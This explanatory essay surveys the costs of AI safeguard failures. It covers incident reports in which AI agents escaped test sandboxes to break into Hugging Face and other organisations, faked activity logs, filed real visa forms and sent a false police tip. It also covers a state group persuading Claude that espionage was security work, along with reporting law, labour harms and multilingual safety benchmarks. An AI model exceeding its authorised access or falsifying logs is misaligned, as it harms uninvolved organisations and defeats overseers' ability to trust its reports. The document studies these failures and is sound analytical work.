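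The sum is probably far more than Hugging Face spent on repairs, though its disclosure gives no figure. If 60 employees worked on the incident for 30 days each at $1,000 a day, and outside specialists cost another $1 million, the total would be $2.8 million. The request is about 36 times that. Lost trust could add a good deal to the company's losses, but the request still looks more like a contribution to everyone's defences than compensation for one company, which makes some sense because anyone could be attacked next.

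OpenAI has met part of the request for records. It helped with Hugging Face's own 23-page report in July, according to Fortune (2026), and published a technical report on 26 August. The August summary quotes some of the agents' messages and reasoning, but these extracts are less useful to outside researchers than complete records because OpenAI chose them. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work, but the summary doesn't mention any grant of computing resources.

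Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently examined the models' behaviour. Their access covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or response, according to Mission Local. Their report therefore gives more information about the models than about whether OpenAI was careless, which someone seeking compensation would need to know. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation that could go further.

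### A lawsuit without the victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST seeks no damages, but wants an order to stop OpenAI accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI says that it has taken a series of actions in response to the incident and that the suit is "completely without merit".

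The suit makes three main arguments:

1. OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. LASST alleges that staff caused the access knowingly or in "willful blindness", by switching off safeguards and giving agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.
2. Making outsiders pay for the results of unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the complaint's phrase "externalizing the harms". It refers to an open letter in which OpenAI and other companies urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority.
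3. OpenAI cannot blame the agents. A California law signed in 2025 prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

LASST first has to show that it can sue. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. In a 2023 case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation's spending to counter a threat to its existing mission can count as such a loss, as long as it didn't spend the money on the lawsuit itself.

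Proving knowledge may be harder. OpenAI's account of late May helps LASST because someone at the company had seen a warning sign, but it also helps OpenAI because the people in charge in July apparently had not understood that sign. The same problem would limit the order LASST wants, since a ban on "knowingly" accessing computers may do little about an escape that nobody at the company notices until afterwards.

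Even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face for any of its work. It would help future victims if the threat of punishment for disobeying a court made OpenAI more careful. Hugging Face could bring its own claim for damages, but it also works with OpenAI and may prefer to negotiate. Smaller victims may have no such relationship and no money for lawyers.

### Anthropic's test incidents

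OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that they were not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the consequences:

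- At one organisation, Claude took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- A harmful program that Claude published ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- Claude got into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

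Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. They could not have protected their customers or sought compensation for an intrusion they didn't know about. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about 1 in 23,500.

The first review also missed an incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found it in August while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. By 9 September it had told all the affected parties, one of which had gone without a warning for at least six months.

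The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and in others it got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. A few involved government sites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check that judgment in most cases.

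The US State Department is an exception because an official spoke to reporters. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes the applications as incomplete and says the model turned to the live site after practice versions failed to load. The department processed none of them, and nobody broke into its systems. Taxpayers presumably paid for some staff time to find and discard the forms, but a larger cost seems unlikely. With 20,000 applications, real applicants might have waited longer.

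A false tip to the police could do more damage. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them one about an unsolved murder. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes Claude Haiku 4.5 as telling a police department, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank. Detectives who take such a message seriously lose hours they could have spent on real evidence, and they may question an innocent person. Nobody consulted the victim's family, who also have an interest in the case.

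The White House responded that AI companies must report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and any Americans who had been harmed. Curi and her colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

### Criminals and spies

When an attacker deliberately uses an AI model, the developer is no longer the only party at fault. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

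The organisations had to investigate and secure their systems whether or not they paid the ransom. People whose records were stolen were also exposed, and paying a ransom cannot guarantee that the thief deleted every copy. A patient in this position never used Claude and, as far as anyone knows, neither did the clinic that held their records.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had persuaded Claude that the task was legitimate security work, and Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the operation. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the organisations it identified.

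These accounts are good evidence of what the attackers did with Claude, since Anthropic could read the conversations, but weak evidence of the total harm. A developer cannot see a victim's repair bill, or attacks that used a competitor's model or one running on the attacker's own computer. Extortion and espionage were common long before chatbots, so some of these victims might have been attacked anyway. AI adds risk mainly by speeding up attacks and reducing the labour they require. One person with an AI agent can attempt break-ins that once needed a team. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports the company's later statement that lone individuals can create threats that were impossible a year earlier.

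### The cost of defence and urgent patching

Many organisations have to spend money and staff time on patching even if no AI system ever breaks into them. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used program, the maker issues a patch and every organisation that runs the program has to install it. Staff must find all the copies, check that the patch won't break anything, and often take a service offline. They also have to hurry, because attackers can study a new patch to work out what it fixes. If AI models find more flaws and exploit them faster, organisations will have to patch more often and faster.

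The Log4j incident did not involve AI, but it gives an idea of how much work a serious software flaw can create for organisations that use the software. Log4j is free software built into a huge number of other products, and in December 2021 its developers disclosed a serious flaw in it. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding, equivalent to about 16 people working full-time for a year.

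A sensible defence can still leave an organisation worse off. Suppose a clinic has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $500,000, an expected loss of $10,000. Attackers then get better AI models, and the chance rises to 5%, which raises the expected loss to $25,000. The clinic can bring the chance back down to 2% by installing five extra urgent patches a year, each of which takes 40 hours of work at $60 an hour. The patches cost $12,000 a year and prevent $15,000 in expected losses, so they are worth installing, but the clinic is still $12,000 a year worse off than it was before the attackers got better models.

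| | Expected loss from break-ins | Extra patching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new AI models | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| After, without extra patching | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| After, with extra patching | $10,000 | $12,000 | $22,000 |

The clinic should patch, because that saves it $3,000. But it is now spending $12,000 a year to be as safe as it was before, and it may not even be a customer of an AI company. Across 200,000 similar organisations, the extra work would cost $2.4 billion a year. Break-in statistics would show no change, so a measure of harm based on incidents would miss the entire cost.

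AI developers should not necessarily pay all of this. The flaws are in other companies' software, and a criminal might have found them eventually. Finding a flaw and reporting it to the software's maker benefits the public, even though installing the patch takes work. OpenAI reported the previously unknown flaws that its models found in another company's software during the July incident. AI can also make defence cheaper, as it did when Hugging Face analysed its logs. If an AI tool cut the clinic's time to install each patch from 40 hours to four, its extra cost would fall to $1,200.

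The balance between attackers and defenders depends on who gets good tools first. Large companies can pay for them and hire people who know how to use them. A small clinic or school often relies on one overworked technician, and organisations in some countries may not be able to get the best defensive models. OpenAI's offer of special access helped Hugging Face only after the intrusion.

### What developers have to report

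The Hugging Face incident became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Officials said the Hugging Face incident didn't qualify. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

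| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
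| Main triggers | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, some kinds of deception by a model | Largely modelled on California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights |

Under California's threshold, a catastrophic risk is one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was surely far below $1 billion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

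The law also has an exception for testing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the exception is worded slightly more narrowly. A developer has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so someone could argue that this was reportable deception. But they would also have to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the state evidently wasn't persuaded.

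The European position is less clear. The voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But it was written mainly for models on the European market, and the prototype behind most of the July intrusion was never going to be sold there. The rules more plausibly cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, as KQED points out, but has no comparable public disclosure rule for the developer whose model did the hacking. Reports under SB 53 go to the state and are exempt from its public records law, according to LexBlog. Even a perfect report would not necessarily reach the organisation that was attacked. Developers that violate SB 53 face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

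Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. It is unclear whether an auditor would have spotted the problem in time, since OpenAI's own staff saw a warning sign and testing continued. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the intrusion.

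### Should developers have to report more?

The best argument for wider reporting is that OpenAI's disclosure led, within a week, to warnings for three organisations that had no connection with OpenAI. Anthropic began its review two days after the disclosure, found three incidents the next day, and notified the victims on 27 July. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on running the same tests with the same misconfiguration.

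Voluntary disclosure is also patchy. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had admitted to containment failures, and KQED rightly notes that the others' silence didn't mean they had none. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. A company that looks carefully for failures and publishes them can end up with a worse reputation than one that never looks, and a legal duty to disclose would reduce that disadvantage.

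But a broad duty to report could overwhelm the officials who receive the reports. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. That review re-identified the four known break-ins and found nothing else as serious. According to Lotz, companies were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents by late September. If they reported 20,000 and an official spent two hours on each, the work would occupy about 19 people for a year, mostly on events like a model using a link-shortening service. Early reports would also often be wrong. Hugging Face could not name the attacker in its first disclosure, and Anthropic missed a case in its first review.

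Publicity can also hurt the victims, because a report that names an organisation and describes its weakness may attract other attackers before the weakness is fixed. Anthropic gave this as one reason for leaving out names. Companies could also avoid the rule by monitoring less, as they could with a duty to report threats of violence.

Most of these problems come from reporting everything to everyone at once. A narrower rule could apply whenever a developer learns that its model has accessed a computer system without the owner's permission, including during testing and regardless of the amount of damage. The developer would warn the owner within a day or two, send the regulator a confidential report, and publish a summary once the owner had fixed the weakness. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's four break-ins, but almost none of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.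 Incidents like the visa forms could go into a periodic list. The burden on developers would be modest because they would already have found the intrusion, which is the expensive part, and the owner could start checking for stolen data months earlier.

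## Which risks fall on workers?

Some workers read or watch disturbing material all day so that a company can build a safeguard. Others have to check an AI system's output, and may be disciplined for missing an error. In Southeast Asia, criminals force trafficked people to run scams with the help of chatbots. The evidence of harm is strongest for content moderators, whom psychologists have surveyed and interviewed, but they mostly review posts for online platforms rather than text for AI models.

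### How a filter for users can harm the people who build it

Before a content filter can recognise descriptions of child abuse, people usually have to read and label many of them. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label such text for a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. Sama is a San Francisco outsourcing company with a major hub in Nairobi, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). TIME reported in January 2023 that some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder and torture. The Kenyan labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that the higher rate also covered its other costs, and that workers could see counsellors.

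A filter can reduce how much disturbing text people read overall while concentrating the exposure on the workers who label passages for it. Suppose a filter needs 200,000 disturbing passages labelled, and 20 people each read 200 a day for 50 days. The finished filter then keeps a million such passages a year from reaching users. Each labeller has read 10,000 passages, while a typical user might have seen one without the filter.

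The harm to a labeller comes from the work of lowering the risk for everyone else. It occurs even if the filter works perfectly, so it is not a safeguard failure.

Testing a model can have a similar effect. Red-teamers repeatedly try to trick a model into producing harmful content and record the results. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that many are contractors without health benefits, and that confidentiality rules may stop them discussing their work. Crowdworkers, who take small tasks through online platforms, often get little or no warning of graphic content, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025). Automation has not solved the problem so far. *Locating Risk* (2025) explains that software has taken over more of the routine labelling, so people increasingly handle hate speech and descriptions of trauma.

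### How common is psychological harm?

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, they spent three hours a day on distressing material and reported 13 unwanted memories of it in the previous two weeks. The paper also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers whose jobs did not involve disturbing content.

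| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, by clinical interview | No interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |

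Five of the 19 American moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The 25.9% for the international group may therefore be too high, since nobody interviewed them. In the interviews, the American moderators were still about eight times as likely as the other American group to have a current mood disorder. Six cases among the 19 moderators and one among the 26 others would give roughly that ratio, so two or three different diagnoses would change it a lot.

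The survey could also understate the harm, because moderators who had already quit could not take part. The international group had no comparison group, so some of the depression among its members may have been unrelated to the work.

Among the international moderators, those who spent more hours a day on distressing material did not have significantly worse PTSD or depression, although earlier surveys cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that distress rose with exposure. Poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression, and moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had worse symptoms of both conditions. Talking less may have worsened their symptoms or resulted from them. Either way, the result is a reason to worry about non-disclosure agreements.

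Much higher figures come from Kenya, where Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with PTSD and other conditions. Lawyers suing Meta filed his reports in December 2024 (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Of those evaluated, 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and their symptoms lasted at least a year after they left the job, according to court records cited in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026). A doctor's assessment is better evidence than a questionnaire, but people who join a lawsuit over trauma are probably worse off than the average moderator, so the 81% cannot be applied to the whole workforce.

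### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He says he earned about $2.20 an hour reviewing posts that included beheadings, and that the job advertisements gave no warning of this. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Meta did not comment directly on the suit, but has said it takes its responsibility to reviewers seriously.

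Meta closed the Nairobi moderation hub in 2023, and 183 moderators then sued, alleging unfair dismissal. They also say that Meta told its next contractor not to hire them. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes how both cases have proceeded. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not based in the country, and that it did not directly employ the moderators. One judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they worked in its software. In June 2023 the court ordered Meta to provide psychiatric and psychological care. Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

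The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead. The judge was due to issue rulings on 12 February 2026 but postponed them that day, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that in November a human rights group, The Oversight Lab, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. By then, Motaung had been in litigation for four and a half years.

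Press reports differ on how much the moderators are claiming. The Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* put the claim at $1.6 billion, while Odongo reports 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. The larger figure may come from a separate lawsuit over hate speech in Ethiopia, for which Nothias mentions a proposed fund of 1.6 billion. Odongo says almost 190 moderators are making the smaller claim, which would be about $147,000 each, while Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, says there are 30, which would be about $930,000 each.

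Companies can also try to change the rules. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal problem to Kenya's president. A draft law before parliament in 2025 could have limited outsourcing companies' liability for labour abuses, and 35 workers challenged it in court.

### Pay, contracts and protection

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 but kept labelling data for AI. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, gave the company 3 out of 10 for working conditions, down from 5 two years earlier. Sama's lowest salary in Kenya from August 2025 was 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, which is more than the legal minimum but less than independent estimates of what it costs to support a family. It offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years.

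Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers because Sama refused access to its sites and did not approve a survey of all its staff. A missing point in the score means Fairwork lacked evidence of good practice, so it does not prove bad practice.

The assessment led Sama to count wellness sessions as paid work under its overtime policy and to add work-related mental illness to its policy on illness and injury. Workers had said that the sessions could fall outside their paid hours, so someone might have had to choose between counselling and free time.

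These protections are less useful if the job can end suddenly. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people, most of them AI training staff, because Meta had ended its contract, according to HapaKenya's *The Oversight Lab blasts Meta, Sama following 1,108 layoffs in Kenya* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) notes that Sama advertises medical cover and mental health support. If those benefits end with the contract, they won't cover treatment for symptoms that last a year longer.

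Conditions elsewhere in the Kenyan industry seem similar. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 data workers. Women had earned an average of about $170 from their main employer in the previous month, and men about $200. Six in ten called the work mentally exhausting. The survey was voluntary and took place during the layoffs, which may have made the answers more negative. Workers quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describe "benching", in which an employer suspends them without pay but keeps them on call. A moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region had to judge posts about the war there. He says reviewers' bonuses fell when the automated system began flagging very ambiguous posts.

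Clients in the United States have faced similar complaints. In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI, its Outlier platform and a related company, alleging that the defendants had not disclosed how disturbing the material would be (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*). Scale has since agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over wages, not psychological harm, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The company disputed the wage claims.

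Another way to protect these workers would be to treat them as research participants. Universities normally require an independent ethics review and informed consent before a study begins, and participants can withdraw. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, explains that researchers disagree about whether people who label data qualify. Even among papers at two major AI conferences that did collect data from human participants, only about 26% reported an ethics review and 18% reported consent.

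### The moral crumple zone

Employers ask other workers to catch a system's errors after it is finished. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

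In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, according to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received probation.

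The driver was clearly at fault for watching television. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works, because their attention drifts, and Uber could have anticipated this. Blaming the driver alone leaves out the company's decision to rely on that monitoring.

#### Lawyers

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and it invented several court cases. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing that cited them without checking them. Both lawyers stood by the cases even after the airline's lawyers could not find them. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

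Courts have dealt with hundreds of filings that contained invented material. In 2025 a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers from one large firm and removed them from a case. One had used ChatGPT, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking the citations. The judge did not punish the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such mistakes.

Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits these lawyers poorly, even though they took the blame and the company that made the chatbot paid nothing. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their work, and clients pay them to do it. Looking up a case takes a few minutes in an ordinary legal database, so a lawyer who skips this check still had plenty of control over the outcome. The client may lose a claim because the lawyer skipped it.

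The makers of legal software may share the blame if they exaggerate its accuracy. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from two leading legal publishers in 2024 and found that the tools gave false or misleading answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The publishers had advertised them as avoiding invented citations.

#### Clinicians and other staff

Doctors may find it hard to check an AI system's work. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of them were trained professionals doing their normal work, and having a duty to check the suggestions did not make them reliable at it.

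Workers also need enough time to check AI output. Suppose a doctor has to approve 30 AI-drafted patient notes a day, and checking each one properly takes four minutes. That is two hours of work. If the hospital allows half an hour, the doctor can properly check only about a quarter of the notes. If one note in 100 contains a serious error, there will be about six errors in 20 working days. The doctor will probably catch one or two and sign the notes containing the others.

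The hospital chose the schedule and saves money from it, but the doctor's name is on the notes. The argument that professionals are paid to check is weak here, because the hospital does not pay for enough time to do so. It is even weaker if the hospital bought the system to find patterns people cannot see, because the doctor then cannot confirm the result.

Social workers who use software to assess families in child welfare cases can face blame whether or not they follow it. Htin describes how people blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

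Htin would make employers responsible for designing the job so that a person can do it. For example, a judge might have to write down their reasoning before seeing the software's score, and hospital staff might practise on cases where the AI is wrong. Htin argues that current laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything. This slightly understates the EU's AI Act, which will require organisations to give the overseers of high-risk systems training, authority and support, although it doesn't specify how many minutes a doctor should get per note.

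### Forced labour in scam compounds

Scam compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Myanmar and Cambodia, where criminals force people to defraud strangers online. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates of at least 120,000 people held in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. Recruiters typically advertise an ordinary office job, and guards then take the new arrivals' passports and may beat those who miss their targets.

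Several sources describe how the compounds use AI:

- **Recruitment.** Interpol said in 2025 that traffickers had used AI to write convincing fake job advertisements.
- **Conversation.** Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who was held in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand, told Reuters that workers there routinely used ChatGPT to write to Americans.
- **Administration.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts that seemed to belong to a scam centre in Myanmar. They had used ChatGPT for scam messages, and also for staff schedules and finances.

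*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, drawing on interviews with 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scams. It estimates that 87% of the labour consists of scripted conversation that a language model could take over. In a week-long experiment, 46% of participants complied with a request from an AI agent, compared with 18% for human operators. Commercial safety filters detected none of the scam conversations, probably because these conversations look like ordinary friendships for weeks.

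It is unclear whether better AI would help or hurt the people held captive in scam compounds. Criminals might traffic fewer people if software can talk to the targets, or they might keep the same number and make each captive handle more targets. Translation also lets them use captives who don't speak the target's language. The compounds were operating before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not create this form of slavery.

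Banning an account protects the next target, but a captive who then misses a quota may be punished. The ban is still justified, but the risk to captives is a reason for developers to share what they know with organisations that help trafficking victims, as well as with the police. Under international guidelines, states should not punish trafficked people for crimes they were forced to commit, but police who raid a compound may struggle to tell captives from willing staff.

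### What each group gains and whether it can refuse

| Group | Gain from the AI product | Main risks | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers and moderators | Wages | Psychological harm, sudden job loss | Legally yes, but they may not know what the job involves or have another |
| Professionals who approve AI output | Time saved, unless the employer fills it with more work | Discipline, fines, damaged reputation | Lawyers often can; hospital staff may have to use what the employer buys |
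| People held in scam compounds | Nothing | Violence, debt, prosecution | No |

A captive who types into ChatGPT counts as a user, but they did not choose to use it and their captors take the proceeds.

A wage compensates data workers for a risk only if they knew about it and could have turned the job down. A labeller who earns $238 a month and has a family to support cannot easily refuse a disturbing task. Even so, the Kenyan workers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch do not want these jobs to disappear. Their organisations are asking for fair pay, clear contracts and psychological support, none of which would make the filters worse.

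## Are some countries more exposed than others?

People in some countries are probably more exposed to safeguard failures than people in others. Their exposure could depend on the language they use, how early their defenders get the best tools, whether their government can put pressure on a foreign developer, and how well households and institutions cope with a loss. Only the effect of language has been measured well. The gap between English and other languages has almost disappeared in some leading models but is still large in many smaller ones. Countries clearly differ in the other three ways, but there is little evidence of how much harm these differences have caused.

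### Safeguards in different languages

Developers have built and tested safeguards mostly in English. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on under 1% of harmful requests in English but on 79% in a group of low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises this result and a 2024 test by Deng and colleagues, in which prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when the user had no harmful aim.

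Newer results are much better for the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 test on 13 models in ten languages. The models gave harmful answers 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were all very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 percentage points worse and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points worse. Two small models, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and Llama 3.1 8B, were 9.4 and 17.4 points worse. Without Mistral Large 3 and the two small models, the average gap is about zero.

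Models can also give more harmful answers in English than in another language. In a separate test on weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive information, Lee and colleagues found that Korean answers scored about 10 points lower than English answers on a 100-point harm scale. But the Korean answers were about half as long, which may explain some of the difference. When the researchers replaced elaborate prompts with short, direct requests, open-source models gave more harmful answers in Korean than in English.

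*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Native speakers checked that the test situations were realistic for their country, and an AI judge scored how safely each model handled harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | English score (out of 100) | African languages | Difference |
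|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | −5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | −19.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | −35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | −43.8 |

A low score doesn't always mean that the model gave dangerous help. The weaker models often produced broken or irrelevant text in African languages, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". Such a reply is of little use to a fraudster, but it also doesn't direct a person in crisis to a helpline. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the same developer as the top-scoring model and may have favoured it.

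Narrowing the gap may take fairly few resources. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter on their data, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size.

Studies with human reviewers found a smaller gap. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere tested two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Japanese and Mandarin fell short of English, as did Swahili, but English did worse than other languages on privacy. The institutes also tried an AI judge, which disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Studies that rely on AI judges may therefore be least accurate in the languages with the fewest good measurements.

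The evidence against Llama 3.1 8B is unusually consistent. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) found no unsafe answers among 75 in English, but 35 among 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The sample is small and software labelled the answers, but the result agrees with the two larger studies. The model dates from 2024, but people can still download and run it.

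Some of the more alarming figures are harder to interpret. According to *LSR* (2026), refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. But a model that replies with gibberish has also not refused, so a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers. *IndicSafe* (2026) rated 18.7% of 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages as unsafe. For one Qwen model, the rate was 49.5%. These rates show that the models often fail in those languages, but not whether they fail more often than in English.

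Two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect safety scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), both in English and across four languages combined. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four. English made up a quarter of the combined set, so Gemini's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

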